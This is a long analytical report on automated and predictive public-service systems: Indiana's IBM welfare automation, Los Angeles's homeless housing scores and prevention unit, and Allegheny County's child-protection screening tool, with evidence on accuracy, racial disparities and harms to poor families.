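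According to a conference poster, *Welfare Programs, Eligibility Tightening, and Financial Distress*, the financial data came from a credit-reporting agency's records on a representative 1 per cent of American consumers, observed once a year at the end of March. The crime figures came from the annual totals that local police forces report to the FBI. Bhardwaj and Tabak controlled for each county's income per head and employment rate. They describe the rise in crime as persistent.

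The credit records cover consumers of every income, and the design does not single out people on benefits. Most of those consumers never had a claim for IBM to process. By Wu and Meyer's figures, the people missing from the three programmes after a year made up at most about 2 per cent of residents. If the share of all consumers with a debt in collection had risen by one percentage point, nearly half of that small group would have needed a new debt in collection, unless the harm spread further. It may well have spread, since many more people lost benefits for a month or two, and relatives borrowed or went without to help. Melinda Jones, whose ten-month-old daughter had cancer, told the Muncie meeting that she had to "beg and borrow" from her family to feed her. Even so, a large average change across a whole county would be hard to attribute to so few people. Bhardwaj and Tabak's abstract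 gives only the direction of the effects, so the abstract is not enough to judge whether their size is plausible.

The recession is also a more serious problem for this study than for Wu and Meyer's. If it had hit the automated counties harder, more people there would have applied for SNAP, which would have hidden some of the loss that IBM caused. But a harder recession would itself lead to unpaid bills, bankruptcies and perhaps thefts, and so would exaggerate the effects that Bhardwaj and Tabak report. Wu and Meyer's unemployment figures suggest that employment fared no worse in the automated counties. Those figures and the controls for income and employment are somewhat reassuring, but neither fully accounts for falling house prices or mortgage defaults. The timing is also coarse. At the end of March 2008, the first 12 counties had been using the system for six months, the next 27 had only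 just switched and the last 20 had not yet switched.

The findings fit what recipients in Muncie described and suggest a poverty trap in the loose sense. A researcher would have to link each person's welfare and credit records to show that a given family lost its benefits and then fell into debt.

### Software or staff

IBM's system was rule-based automation, so Indiana offers no direct evidence about risk scores. Its evidence about software is also limited, because so much else changed at once. Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, an early presentation of the research, lists zero tolerance for errors, the resubmission of all documents and long waits at call centres. Other changes included poorly trained operators, a private contractor under pressure to process cases on time, and the loss of a caseworker who could phone a client about a missing payslip. All of these changes came together,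 and only in the automated counties, so comparing those counties with the others gives the effect of the whole package.

Some of the timing suggests that staffing and management contributed to the problem. SNAP enrolment began to recover around the time of the corrective plan in 2009, while IBM was still running the system, and the hybrid system that followed brought back local caseworkers without returning entirely to paper. But people who had lost benefits were also reapplying by then, which would have raised enrolment under almost any arrangement. To separate the causes, Indiana would have needed a third group of counties with the new software and the old caseworkers.

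The rule that did the harm is easier to identify. Benefits ended unless the agency had logged every document by a deadline, so recipients lost them even when the agency made the mistake. Clerks could enforce such a rule with paper files, though perhaps not as consistently or across as many counties at once.

Indiana has recently begun checking eligibility more often again. In 2025 the welfare agency started to re-examine more than 1.8 million recipients after asking for very little proof for four and a half years, and Medicaid enrolment fell by 343,000 in a year, according to Indiana Public Media's *The human cost of fighting fraud, ending emergency Medicaid* (2026). Many of those people may no longer have qualified. Others describe delays and unread applications much like those of 2008. A woman named Moore went to her local office daily with thousands of pages of documents, but the agency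 still let the coverage she was seeking lapse for months and told her she had not complied. The agency now makes interim Medicaid checks every quarter, News From The States reports, and from January 2027 members of the Healthy Indiana Plan, the state's expanded Medicaid programme, must renew at least every six months instead of once a year. TANF families had the same schedule when IBM took over.

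## Los Angeles: scoring homeless people for scarce housing

Eubanks's second case is a system that scores homeless people in Los Angeles to decide who gets scarce housing. It ranks people by need, whereas Indiana's software closed cases under fixed rules. For most of the Los Angeles system's history, the score came from a questionnaire with set points for each answer, without a statistical model.

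### Coordinated entry and the VI-SPDAT

Los Angeles's system for housing homeless people used to favour whoever could best navigate a complicated bureaucracy, according to Marc Tousignant of the nonprofit Enterprise Community Partners in KCRW's *Karen Bass introduces new system for homeless housing*. Under coordinated entry, which was introduced in response, all the agencies in an area use one assessment, record the results in one database and fill vacancies from one list. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required this of the communities it funds since 2012, according to CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), a study of the Los Angeles system by researchers from two local universities. Los Angeles tried it first on Skid Row, a downtown district where many homeless people live, and had extended it across the county by 2014.

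It chose the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), an assessment from the consultancy OrgCode. The assessment's 35 multiple-choice questions cover where a person sleeps, how long she has gone without a stable home, and how often she has been to an emergency room or in a police cell. The interviewer also asks whether she has tried to harm herself, whether anyone forces her to do things, whether she owes money, and whether she drinks, takes drugs or sells her medication. In the script for a Canadian edition, OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2020), the interviewer explains the purpose and asks for very short answers.

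An answer that indicates a problem usually adds one point, though some points require several problems at once. In the second version, a total of four or more recent contacts with hospitals, ambulances, crisis services or police adds one point. Being 60 or older adds another. A single adult can score up to 17, and the total determines which of three offers they get.

| Score | Usual offer |
|---|---|
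| 8 or more | Permanent supportive housing: a subsidised home with no time limit, plus services such as mental health care |
| 4 to 7 | Rapid rehousing: temporary help with rent |
| 0 to 3 | No special programme; staff point the person to ordinary affordable housing |

In practice, many people with scores below 8 got nothing. The bands are also based on the assumption that the people in most danger need the most intensive help, which is not necessarily true. CESTTRR notes that some people with high scores do well with rapid rehousing and some with low scores may need supportive housing.

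### People who scored too low

Gary Boatwright, whom Eubanks met while researching *Automating Inequality*, was 64 and living in a tent in downtown Los Angeles. He had taken the survey three times and still had no home. He thought the system passed over people like him, who coped a little better than others on the street.

To be ranked, Boatwright and thousands of others had told strangers about their health, their debts and illegal things they had done. According to Eubanks, the consent form let well over a hundred organisations see the answers for seven years, and police could ask for the answers without a warrant. Someone who scores 5 gives up as much privacy as someone who scores 15 but may get nothing in return.

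People also lose points when they withhold sensitive information. If a woman trades sex for a place to sleep but does not tell an outreach worker when they first meet, she will look safer than she is. In 2020, CESTTRR surveyed 45 staff at 18 agencies that used the tool. More than two-thirds called the sensitivity of the questions a serious challenge, and about half said the same of clients' trust. Only 13 per cent thought the tool worked very well for white clients, and 6 per cent thought so for Black clients.

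### How well the score found people at risk

The largest test on Los Angeles data comes from the same project. The researchers linked 71,747 surveys, which 54,543 people had completed between July 2015 and October 2018, to county records for the following two years. With a board of advisers, most of whom had been homeless, they chose the "adverse events" that a good score should predict: an emergency or inpatient visit to a county hospital, a mental health crisis, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of a substance use disorder, and death.

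The VI-SPDAT predicted adverse events hardly better than chance. Given two people chosen at random, one who later had an adverse event and one who did not, it ranked the first higher 54 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.54). A coin toss would do so half the time, and a perfect score would always do so. A model using about 100 items, including people's past use of county services, reached 0.83, so the events were more predictable than the VI-SPDAT's result suggests. But that accuracy comes from tracking people through hospital, benefit and jail records, and Eubanks objects to this sort of data-gathering.

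The errors also differed by race. Black people make up 9 per cent of the Los Angeles population and about 30 per cent of its homeless people. Among people who later had an adverse event, the average risk implied by the score was 46 per cent for white people, about 43 per cent for Latino people and about 40 per cent for Black people. Black people in this group therefore tended to rank below white people and were more likely to miss a cut-off.

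The 0.54 figure may not accurately reflect how well the old tool worked. High scorers were more likely to get housing, which may have prevented some of the events and made the score look worse than it was. The researchers adjusted for this when they built a replacement. County records also miss many events, such as assaults that nobody reports.

Studies elsewhere suggest the same, though. Researchers writing for Homeless Hub (2018), a Canadian research site, found little or no independent evidence for the tool's reliability or validity. In their data on 1,495 people in a Midwestern county, people's scores did not significantly predict whether they would return to homeless services, but the type of housing they received did. Petry, Hill and colleagues compared scores with returns to homelessness in 16 American communities, but cautioned that administrative records do not allow a formal test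 of validity. A later study, summarised in NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), examined assessors' consistency and found limits to the reliability of the whole family of tools.

### The replacement

In December 2020, OrgCode itself told communities to phase out the VI-SPDAT. Los Angeles kept the survey but gave the score less weight. Los Angeles CES's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) required an adult to have either a score of 8 or the backing of a case conference, where staff discuss clients individually. Agencies then ranked those who passed by how long they had been homeless or enrolled in a programme. The guidance also required identity papers and proof of a Social Security number, both of which people living on the street easily lose, for nearly every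 match. Previously, these documents had only been preferred.

Meanwhile, the CESTTRR researchers were building a new score from the old survey answers. A version tuned only for accuracy reached an AUC of 0.64. Adjusting it so that errors fell about equally on each racial group lowered the AUC to 0.60 and cut the gaps between groups to less than one percentage point. Only nine questions were needed statistically, but the advisers thought that too few and restored others, bringing the total to 19. Of the people in the top tenth on the new score, 57 per cent had an adverse event, compared with 49 per cent of those in the top tenth on the old score.

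The new points depend heavily on which outcomes the tool is meant to predict. Being held by police for more than 24 hours in the past six months earns five points, more than any other answer, while an overnight hospital stay earns one. Jail bookings are among those outcomes, and recent detention predicts them well, so contact with the police moves a person up the housing list. Someone who has avoided police and hospitals may be in as much danger but will score lower.

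The researchers calculated the replacement's accuracy on a third of the surveys, which they had set aside at the start. Those surveys used the old questions, most of which the advisers later reworded, so the test did not measure its accuracy with the new wording. A pilot with 18 case managers at nine agencies and a few dozen clients found that people were comfortable with the new wording, but it was much too small to show whether the new answers predict anything better.

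The new version is called the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT). According to Los Angeles County (2025), the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), a joint city-county agency that oversees coordinated entry, planned to introduce it during 2025 as staff completed a training course. LAHSA also planned to evaluate whether the scores had become fairer. Training courses were still running in April 2026 (*Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, 2026).

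### Too few homes for any ranking

Eubanks quotes the lawyer Gary Blasi, who says that homelessness is "not a systems engineering problem, it's a carpentry problem". If 20 people need homes and there are ten, even a perfect ranking only changes which ten go without. LAist reports that the county has more than 75,000 homeless people, about 16,000 beds in shelters and other interim housing, and about 5,000 people waiting for a bed. LAHSA counts 27,994 placements in permanent housing in 2024, but other people lose their homes every month.

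The CESTTRR researchers designed an algorithm that recommends a type of housing for each person based on how much difference it is likely to make. They estimated that, with the same stock of housing, it would have raised the share of people who stayed out of homelessness for two years by about 1.9 percentage points over what actually happened. Across Los Angeles that would be hundreds of people, which is a worthwhile gain but small compared with the housing shortage.

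Better administration could still free some places. Thousands of shelter beds can be empty on a given night because providers do not know where the beds are, according to LAist. Supportive housing also has vacancies, and in December 2025 a city council committee asked the agencies whether the minimum score, which they had recently lowered, was keeping units empty (Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025)).

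Federal money for the system is now in doubt. HUD announced in June 2026 that it would suspend all funding to LAHSA. A judge has kept the suspension on hold while key roles pass to the county (Schrank, 2026, *Judge keeps Trump suspension of LAHSA on hold*). Delays to federal grants were also likely to affect more than 50 local providers, according to *LA providers say federal funding delays ‘wreaking havoc’ in homeless services system* (Cramer, 2026).

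### The Accuracy Trap

Scarcity may also make a more accurate score more unequal. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, consider two groups, A and B, that differ a little on average in whatever an agency is ranking, such as risk. The agency helps everyone whose score is above a threshold, t. The disparity, D, is the ratio of the two groups' chances of getting help:

D = P(score in group A > t) / P(score in group B > t)

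The threshold, t, rises as help becomes scarcer. The gap, Δ, is the difference between the groups' average true risk, and the fidelity, ρ, is how closely the score follows true risk, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect score. When help is very scarce, D grows roughly in proportion to exp(t × ρ × Δ). Because the three terms multiply, the same improvement in accuracy can have a much larger effect on D when help is scarce than when it is plentiful.

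In their simulation, the groups' average risks are half a standard deviation apart. With a perfect score and enough help for 5 per cent of people, 7.4 per cent of group A get help and 2.6 per cent of group B, so D is 0.074 / 0.026, or about 2.8. The same settings give these ratios for other cases:

| Share of people who get help | Poor score (ρ = 0.2) | Perfect score (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
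| 5% | 1.2 | 2.8 |

A poor score lets some members of group B through by luck, and a better one removes the luck.

Moon and colleagues tested the model on two sets of real data, neither of which concerns housing or Los Angeles. The first came from 583 families with cases at a Toronto child welfare agency. A language model read the case notes and scored how far each family was from its agreed goals. The top 5 per cent of scores included 9.1 per cent of families served by inner-city teams and 3.2 per cent of those served by outer teams, a ratio of 2.8 again. For the second test, the researchers used American cancer records to predict deaths from breast cancer. The top 5 per cent included 8.8 per cent of Black patients and 4.5 per cent of white patients. When the researchers added random noise to the scores to imitate less accurate ones, the disparities shrank.

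The model does not show that the larger disparity is unfair. If one group is in more danger, an agency that wants to help the people in the most danger should choose more people from that group. The trap is more troubling when the score measures something other than need, as a score weighted towards arrests may. The model also applies less to the VI-SPDAT, whose scores were mostly noise, than to the record-based models that could replace it.

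### Queues, caseworkers and lotteries

Officials can fairly reply to Eubanks that there has to be some way to decide who gets the next empty flat. She accepts that the choice is hard, and told NPR she would not want to be the caseworker who has to make it. A score is therefore best judged against the other ways of choosing.

First come, first served is simple and requires little information from applicants, but it favours people who hear about a vacancy early and have a working phone. Ranking by time spent homeless avoids that problem but has others. Seattle and the surrounding county stopped using the VI-SPDAT in 2020 and since April 2023 have ranked people mainly by how long they say they have been homeless. *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), from the homelessness authority there, KCRHA, describes this rule as inequitable, reliant on people's own reports, and poor at reflecting other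 known risks such as age. Los Angeles's scoring system also includes a first-come, first-served step. When a new building is nearly ready, the agencies notify twice as many eligible people as there are units, and the building's managers process applications in the order they arrive, so a person with a high score can still lose a unit to someone who applied sooner.

Case conferences in Los Angeles let caseworkers consider things that no form asks about. But caseworkers can also favour clients they like, as Eubanks acknowledges. CESTTRR suggests that even the VI-SPDAT may have been better than unaided judgment, but it did not measure how well caseworkers would have done without the tool.

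The strongest argument against the old score is that, by the measure used in Los Angeles, a lottery among everyone who qualified would have identified people at risk almost as well. A lottery would also have treated racial groups alike, and nobody would have had to answer 35 intimate questions. The case for the new score is stronger because it finds somewhat more of the people at risk, but an AUC of 0.60 is still a weak basis for choosing between two people a point apart. As a compromise, Moon and colleagues suggest that an agency group people into broad bands of risk and draw lots within each.

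### Predicting who will lose a home

Los Angeles County already does something like this in its Homelessness Prevention Unit, which began work in 2021 and uses prediction to offer people help before they become homeless. A model built by the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, searches county records, including those of emergency room visits, psychiatric admissions, food assistance and arrests. It picks out people with about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless in the next 18 months, LAist reports. The unit then chooses people at random from this high-risk list and phones them, though they have not asked for help.

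People who enrol get a case manager for four to six months and an average of $6,469 towards rent, debts, food or anything else that would help stabilise the household (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025, *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*). The total cost is a little over $12,000 per household. About three in four of the people flagged would not have become homeless without help, but they could probably still use the money and advice.

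The model reaches people missed by ordinary prevention programmes, which generally wait for people to come forward. The California Policy Lab found that, over two financial years, only 23 people were both on the model's list and enrolled in one of the county's main prevention programmes. But the model can only find people with county records, so someone in equal trouble who has never used a county service will not get a call.

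The evidence that the unit prevents homelessness is still preliminary. During the pilot, staff tried to reach 1,620 people and enrolled 335. Over the next 18 months, 1.8 per cent of those enrolled, or about six people, entered interim housing or a street outreach programme, compared with 6.2 per cent of the rest, after adjusting for differences in their records. Blackwell and colleagues report this as a 71 per cent reduction. On the broadest measure, any sign of homelessness in county records, the figures were 26.6 and 30.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both differences are just over four percentage points. If the programme caused them, it had to help about 23 households to keep one out of homelessness, at a total cost of roughly $280,000, not counting any other benefits to the families.

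The programme may not have caused the better outcomes among people who enrolled. People in the middle of an eviction are harder to reach by phone and more likely to lose their homes, which would make the enrolled group look better even if the help did nothing. But the unit had assigned people to case managers largely at random, and those whose case manager had a higher enrolment rate fared better, which suggests that the help had some effect. Janey Rountree, who directs the California Policy Lab, told LAist that 90 per cent of participants complete the programme and still have a home. However, most people with a one-in-four risk of homelessness over 18 months would still have a home after six months without any help.

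A randomised trial that began in February 2023 should give a firmer answer. Staff contact one randomly chosen group from the high-risk list and not the other, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the offer of help. The trial also tests whether more money makes a difference by randomly varying the maximum amount, which County News reports is $4,000 or $6,000 for single people. Because only about 35 per cent of the people staff try to reach have enrolled, the researchers need around 1,000 participants to detect an effect, and then have to follow them for 18 months. No results are out yet, and Blackwell and colleagues do not expect any before 2027.

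## Allegheny County: a child-protection score built on public records

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people, searches its records when somebody reports a family for suspected neglect, and uses the result to help decide whether to investigate. Los Angeles County searches similar records to find households to phone with an offer of help. Allegheny is Eubanks's third case, and the only one of the three that used a statistical model from the start.

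### From the hotline call to the score

Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of any report of abuse or severe neglect, and such reports made up 17 per cent of the total in 2015. The county can investigate or dismiss the rest, which include most reports of neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. It dismissed about half of them in the years before it adopted the tool, according to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), a set of reports from the county's Department of Human Services.

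When a teacher, neighbour or relative calls, a screener takes down the allegation and the names of the children, parents and other adults involved. She looks them up in the county's data warehouse, which links records from 21 sources, including child protection, the county jail, juvenile probation and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. She then runs the model and discusses the case with a supervisor, who makes the decision. This usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. The office handled 11,751 discretionary reports in 2017.

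For each child in the household, the model estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years. In simplified form:

chance of removal = f(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a recorded fact, such as how many times people reported the child in the past year. The developers chose the constant, a, and the weights, b, to fit what happened after reports made between 2010 and 2014. The function f turns the total into a probability.

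The developers converted this probability to a rank from 1 to 20, which the screener sees instead. Each step covers 5 per cent of the children in the past data, so a child who scores 20 has a higher predicted risk than 95 per cent of them. But when the developers tested the second version, courts had removed only about 55 per cent of the children who scored 20.

The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5, but a teenage brother scores 18, she sees the brother's result. A household counts as high-risk when any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. The screener then sees a high-risk alert instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "investigate" unless a supervisor overrides it. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 per cent of children by design, but about 24 per cent of reports met the high-risk rule.

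A corresponding rule recommends dismissing low-risk reports. At first it applied only if every score was 10 or below and every child was aged 12 or over, which covered 4 per cent of reports. The county has since widened it to scores of up to 12 and children aged 7 or over (Allegheny County DHS (2024)).

Supervisors often override the software. Under the first version, the county investigated only 61 per cent of the reports that the tool labelled "mandatory", and 31 per cent of those it rated low. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that many of the rejected high-risk cases involved older children and allegations that staff did not consider abuse or neglect. For part of the first year, a software fault made the tool display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, reports that screeners' decisions followed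 the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the displayed ones. Screeners could still read the family's records and hear the allegation. The investigators who visit the home never see the score, and neither do the courts.

### Which benefit records the model used

According to the published list, about 16 of the roughly 70 predictors in Version 1's main model recorded whether, or for how long, someone in the household had received SNAP, TANF or Supplemental Security Income. A second model, which predicted whether somebody would report the family again, also used medical assistance records. The county dropped the second model and the benefit records in Version 2 (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*).

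| | Version 1 (August 2016 to November 2018) | Version 2 (from late 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Removal within two years if the county investigates, and another report within two years if it does not | Removal within two years |
| Benefit records | SNAP, TANF, Supplemental Security Income, medical assistance | None taken directly |
| Other signs of poverty | Local poverty rate | Local poverty rate, and whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth |
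| The current allegation | Left out | Included, at the screeners' request |
| Accuracy in predicting removal (AUC) | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The developers first estimated Version 1's accuracy at about 0.77. This was too high because some children in the test data had siblings in the data used to build the model.

They dropped the benefit records because the format of the data had changed and no longer matched the records used to build the model. Version 2 still included Medicaid data from the birth records. It also counted allegations such as "no/inadequate home" and, in earlier reports, "inadequate physical care", either of which can describe a family that has simply run out of money. The lists don't give the weights, so they don't show whether an item raised or lowered a score.

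The reasons for dropping the second model were more substantial. A high score could reflect a custody dispute in which one parent kept calling the hotline. Black children were also most over-represented at the reporting stage, so a model that predicted new reports carried that imbalance into its scores.

### Poverty as evidence of neglect

Eubanks's first objection is that the model covers only families who use public services, and this limitation underlies the feedback loop she describes. She told Gizmodo that the model therefore "over-surveils working families".

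Her second objection is that poverty can look like neglect. She interviewed a father whom child protection staff had investigated for medical neglect because he could not afford the medicine an emergency room prescribed for his daughter. She argues that a human might see that the family needed money, while a model records only that a child went without treatment. But this mistake can happen without a model, because the person who reports the father and the person who decides to investigate him can both confuse poverty with neglect.

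Allegheny County DHS replied that using services does not always raise a score. It reported that under Version 1, for 45 per cent of families, receiving benefits such as SNAP or TANF went with a lower score than similar families had without them. The effect depended on who had the benefit, for how long and how recently. This is a fair answer to the claim that the model simply added points for being on welfare, but for up to 55 per cent of families, benefits raised the score or made no difference. The reply also doesn't address parents who pay for private drug treatment, which the model cannot count.

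Families with few records were investigated less often. About 10 per cent of reports had no score in April 2017 because the warehouse held only basic details, such as age and address, on the people involved. Under Version 1, the county investigated 23 per cent of unscored reports, compared with 41 per cent of all discretionary reports. Some of the difference may be justified, since a family with no earlier reports may be at lower risk. The tool also may not have caused the difference, since screeners already read people's histories before it existed.

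The developers have a better reply to the charge that the score measures only contact with government. They linked the reports to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children whatever their parents' income. Compared with other reported children, those in high-risk reports under Version 2 had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an injury that suggested abuse. As a check, Vaithianathan and colleagues looked at cancer, which bad parenting does not cause, and found no strong link with the score for children overall. They concluded that the score picks out children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

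That conclusion looks too strong when the results are separated by race. Among children who were not Black, the odds were 1.68 times as high for cancer and 1.60 times as high for abusive injury. Cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, but the score was expected to have no link with cancer, and in this group it had one. The score may partly reflect general ill health, or how often a family goes to hospital. Among Black children there was no link with cancer, but the link with abusive injury was also weaker, with odds 1.23 times as high. The tests therefore support the view that high-scoring children get hurt more often, but they do not show whether their parents are to blame.

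Predicting removal has a related problem. The county argues that removals are reasonably independent of its staff because a judge decides and everyone has a lawyer, but the judge sees only the cases the county has taken up. If caseworkers tend to mistake poverty for neglect, past removals will include those mistakes, and a model trained on them will learn to repeat them. Vaithianathan and colleagues themselves call it a valid concern that such models may predict how the system responds to a family rather than the danger to the child.

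The county's strongest argument is that the old system worked badly. Before 2016, screeners dismissed a quarter of the reports that the model would have put in the highest-risk group, and half of the children in that group whom they did investigate went into foster care within two years. They also investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk reports, and only 1 per cent of those investigations led to foster care. If the scores are even roughly right, hundreds of families a year were investigated for little reason, and many of them were presumably poor too.

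### Investigations before and after 2016

The tool changed which families the county investigated more than it changed how many. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, the first study the county commissioned, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the county began using the tool with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They checked whether the later monthly figures departed from the earlier trend. They also compared individual children, adjusting for differences such as age and household.

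The overall rate of investigation did not rise significantly, but a larger share of the investigated children had a case opened for services or were reported again within 60 days, which suggests that screeners were better at choosing whom to investigate. Children whose reports were dismissed were still as likely as before to be reported again, except those aged four to six, who became slightly more likely to be after the county changed a separate rule on home visits. The 11 screeners with enough cases to compare were no more consistent than before, though the test could have detected only a very large change.

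The second study covered October 2019 to March 2021. It found a rise of 2 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, with fewer investigations of low-scoring children and more of high-scoring ones. But the share of investigated children who had a case opened fell by 8 points, or about a fifth, whereas the first study had found an increase. Allegheny County DHS's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), attributes the fall to other policy changes, and the evidence for this is good. Case openings also fell by 18 per cent among reports of abuse and severe neglect, which are screened without the tool. Most of the study period was also during the pandemic, when schools were often closed and family life had changed. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for the time of year and the children's characteristics, but no adjustment can fully remove the pandemic's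 effects.

Removals from home after investigations of discretionary reports also fell. They fell less after mandatory investigations, and that smaller fall could have been due to chance. The county takes this as a sign that the tool may have helped, which is a reasonable but uncertain inference.

### Why the studies of race seem to conflict

Black people make up 13.5 per cent of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of its child-protection reports involve a Black child. The model leaves out race on the developers' advice, but jail records and other predictors are closely correlated with race.

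The most detailed study of the tool's effect on this gap is *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024). Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool for the county. The study uses difference-in-differences on reports from 2010 to 2020, comparing the change for Black children with the change for white children.

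Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved a white child. The tool cut this gap by 31 per cent overall, and by 48 per cent among children with the same score. The gap in removals within three months of an investigation fell by 1.7 percentage points, also 48 per cent. Rittenhouse and colleagues added the mandatory investigations as a further comparison group, to check that Black and white families' circumstances were not converging, and got similar results for removals. The county's 2024 research summary gives a 73 per cent fall in the removal gap, but that figure comes from an earlier draft of their paper.

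The second county-commissioned study also found that the gaps narrowed. The gap in opened cases fell by 92 per cent, which was statistically significant. The gap in investigations fell by 32 per cent and the gap in removals disappeared, but neither of these results was statistically significant.

Research by Cheng and colleagues (2022) seems to contradict that of Rittenhouse and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool's own recommendations were racially unequal and that screeners reduced the inequality by overriding them. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, call this ironic, because the county had bought the tool to correct the screeners' biases. Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with a hypothetical office that always followed it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them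 with the same office before it had the tool. Suppose the racial gap in investigations was 11 points with screeners alone, 15 with the tool alone and 8 with both. Both papers would be right, because the gap was smaller with both than with either alone. The comparison with earlier practice is more useful to a county deciding whether to keep the tool, and the findings of Cheng and colleagues are a good reason to let screeners keep the power to override it.

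*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool's scores by Gerchick and colleagues, was published in 2023 by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights organisation. The auditors found that a slightly updated Version 2 of the tool labelled 33 per cent of Black households as high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. Showing one result for the whole household increased the scores of all families, and Black households received the highest scores more often. The county's policy of assessing every child in the home is older than the tool, but the developers could have shown a separate score for each child. The auditors asked the county for comment twice and had received none when they published.

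The 33 and 20 per cent figures are also consistent with a shrinking gap, because they describe a difference in labels, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues measured what screeners did before and after they had those labels. A narrower gap need not mean fewer investigations of Black families. In the first county-commissioned study, the gap in opened cases narrowed mainly because the county opened more cases on white children, while investigations of Black children declined only slightly.

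The auditors' other main complaint is that some predictors record things a family can never change, such as whether a parent has ever been on juvenile probation. HRDAG (2023), a human rights statistics group that worked on the audit, quotes the auditors as writing that these predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families. The county says scores are not permanent because they change with the data. Unfounded reports do disappear from its system after about 16 months, which helps parents who were wrongly reported but doesn't help those who were once on juvenile probation.

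These comparisons are all by race, while Eubanks's objections are about poverty. The two overlap, but a tool could make the treatment of Black and white families more equal while leading to investigations of more poor families of both races. The evaluations do not provide the data needed to test this, which are investigation rates for families with and without benefits, before and after 2016.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

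The best test of whether such scores protect children comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where Grimon and Mills gave child-protection workers access to a similar score for randomly chosen reports. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The pattern suggested that workers with the score could concentrate on other important details of the allegation.

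This is stronger evidence than anything from Allegheny County, because the reports that came with a score were chosen at random. Hospital visits for injuries are also a better measure of harm than removals, which are the agency's own decision. According to Allegheny County DHS, the score also halved the gap between Black and white children in investigations during the trial and reduced the gap in injury hospitalisations by 56 per cent.

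The racial results may not apply elsewhere, since Black children made up only 4 per cent of the children in Larimer County's child-protection system. Workers there also received the score only as information. In Allegheny County a high score sets the default decision to "investigate", and the effects on race were concentrated in those high-scoring reports. Still, the trial makes it hard to argue that a score built on public records can only harm the families it ranks, because some of them benefit greatly if fewer children are injured.

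### What an investigation can cost a family

The two county-commissioned studies and Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports, investigations, opened cases and removals. They didn't follow parents' wages, benefits, debts or rent, so they can't show whether a high score makes a family poorer.

An investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may gather medical records, and has up to 60 days to finish. A parent with an hourly job may have to miss shifts for the investigation, even if the investigator finds nothing wrong. If the county opens a case, it may require the parent to attend services, which take more time.

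Removal costs a family more, because a parent whose only child enters foster care can lose TANF, and SNAP pays less to a smaller household. Some states also charge parents towards the cost of foster care. A parent who falls behind on the rent as a result may have no suitable home for the child to return to. Her time to find one is limited, because a 1997 federal law generally requires states to move to end parental rights once a child has spent 15 of the past 22 months in foster care. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, studied caseworkers' notes at an agency in the Midwest and found that parents were under heavy surveillance and had little say in decisions. They argue that the system is a source of risk to families, though they did not estimate its financial cost.

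Under Version 1, only about 9 per cent of investigations of discretionary reports led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. For most families, any burden would come from the investigation itself, and the tool has probably shifted that burden from low-scoring to high-scoring families without adding much to the total.

### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The county still uses the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. A third version was in use by 2023. The ACLU auditors, who received that version's weights, believe several of the design choices they criticised still affect it.

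Illinois and Los Angeles County shut down earlier predictive programmes, and Oregon stopped using its own in June 2022 over concerns about race. But by 2024 Los Angeles County was again using a decision aid of this kind, and three Colorado counties, including Larimer, were using one too.

The Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the Allegheny tool. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, cites the article. It is unclear whether the department reached any conclusion. The county's page lists the evaluations and an ethical review but does not mention an inquiry.

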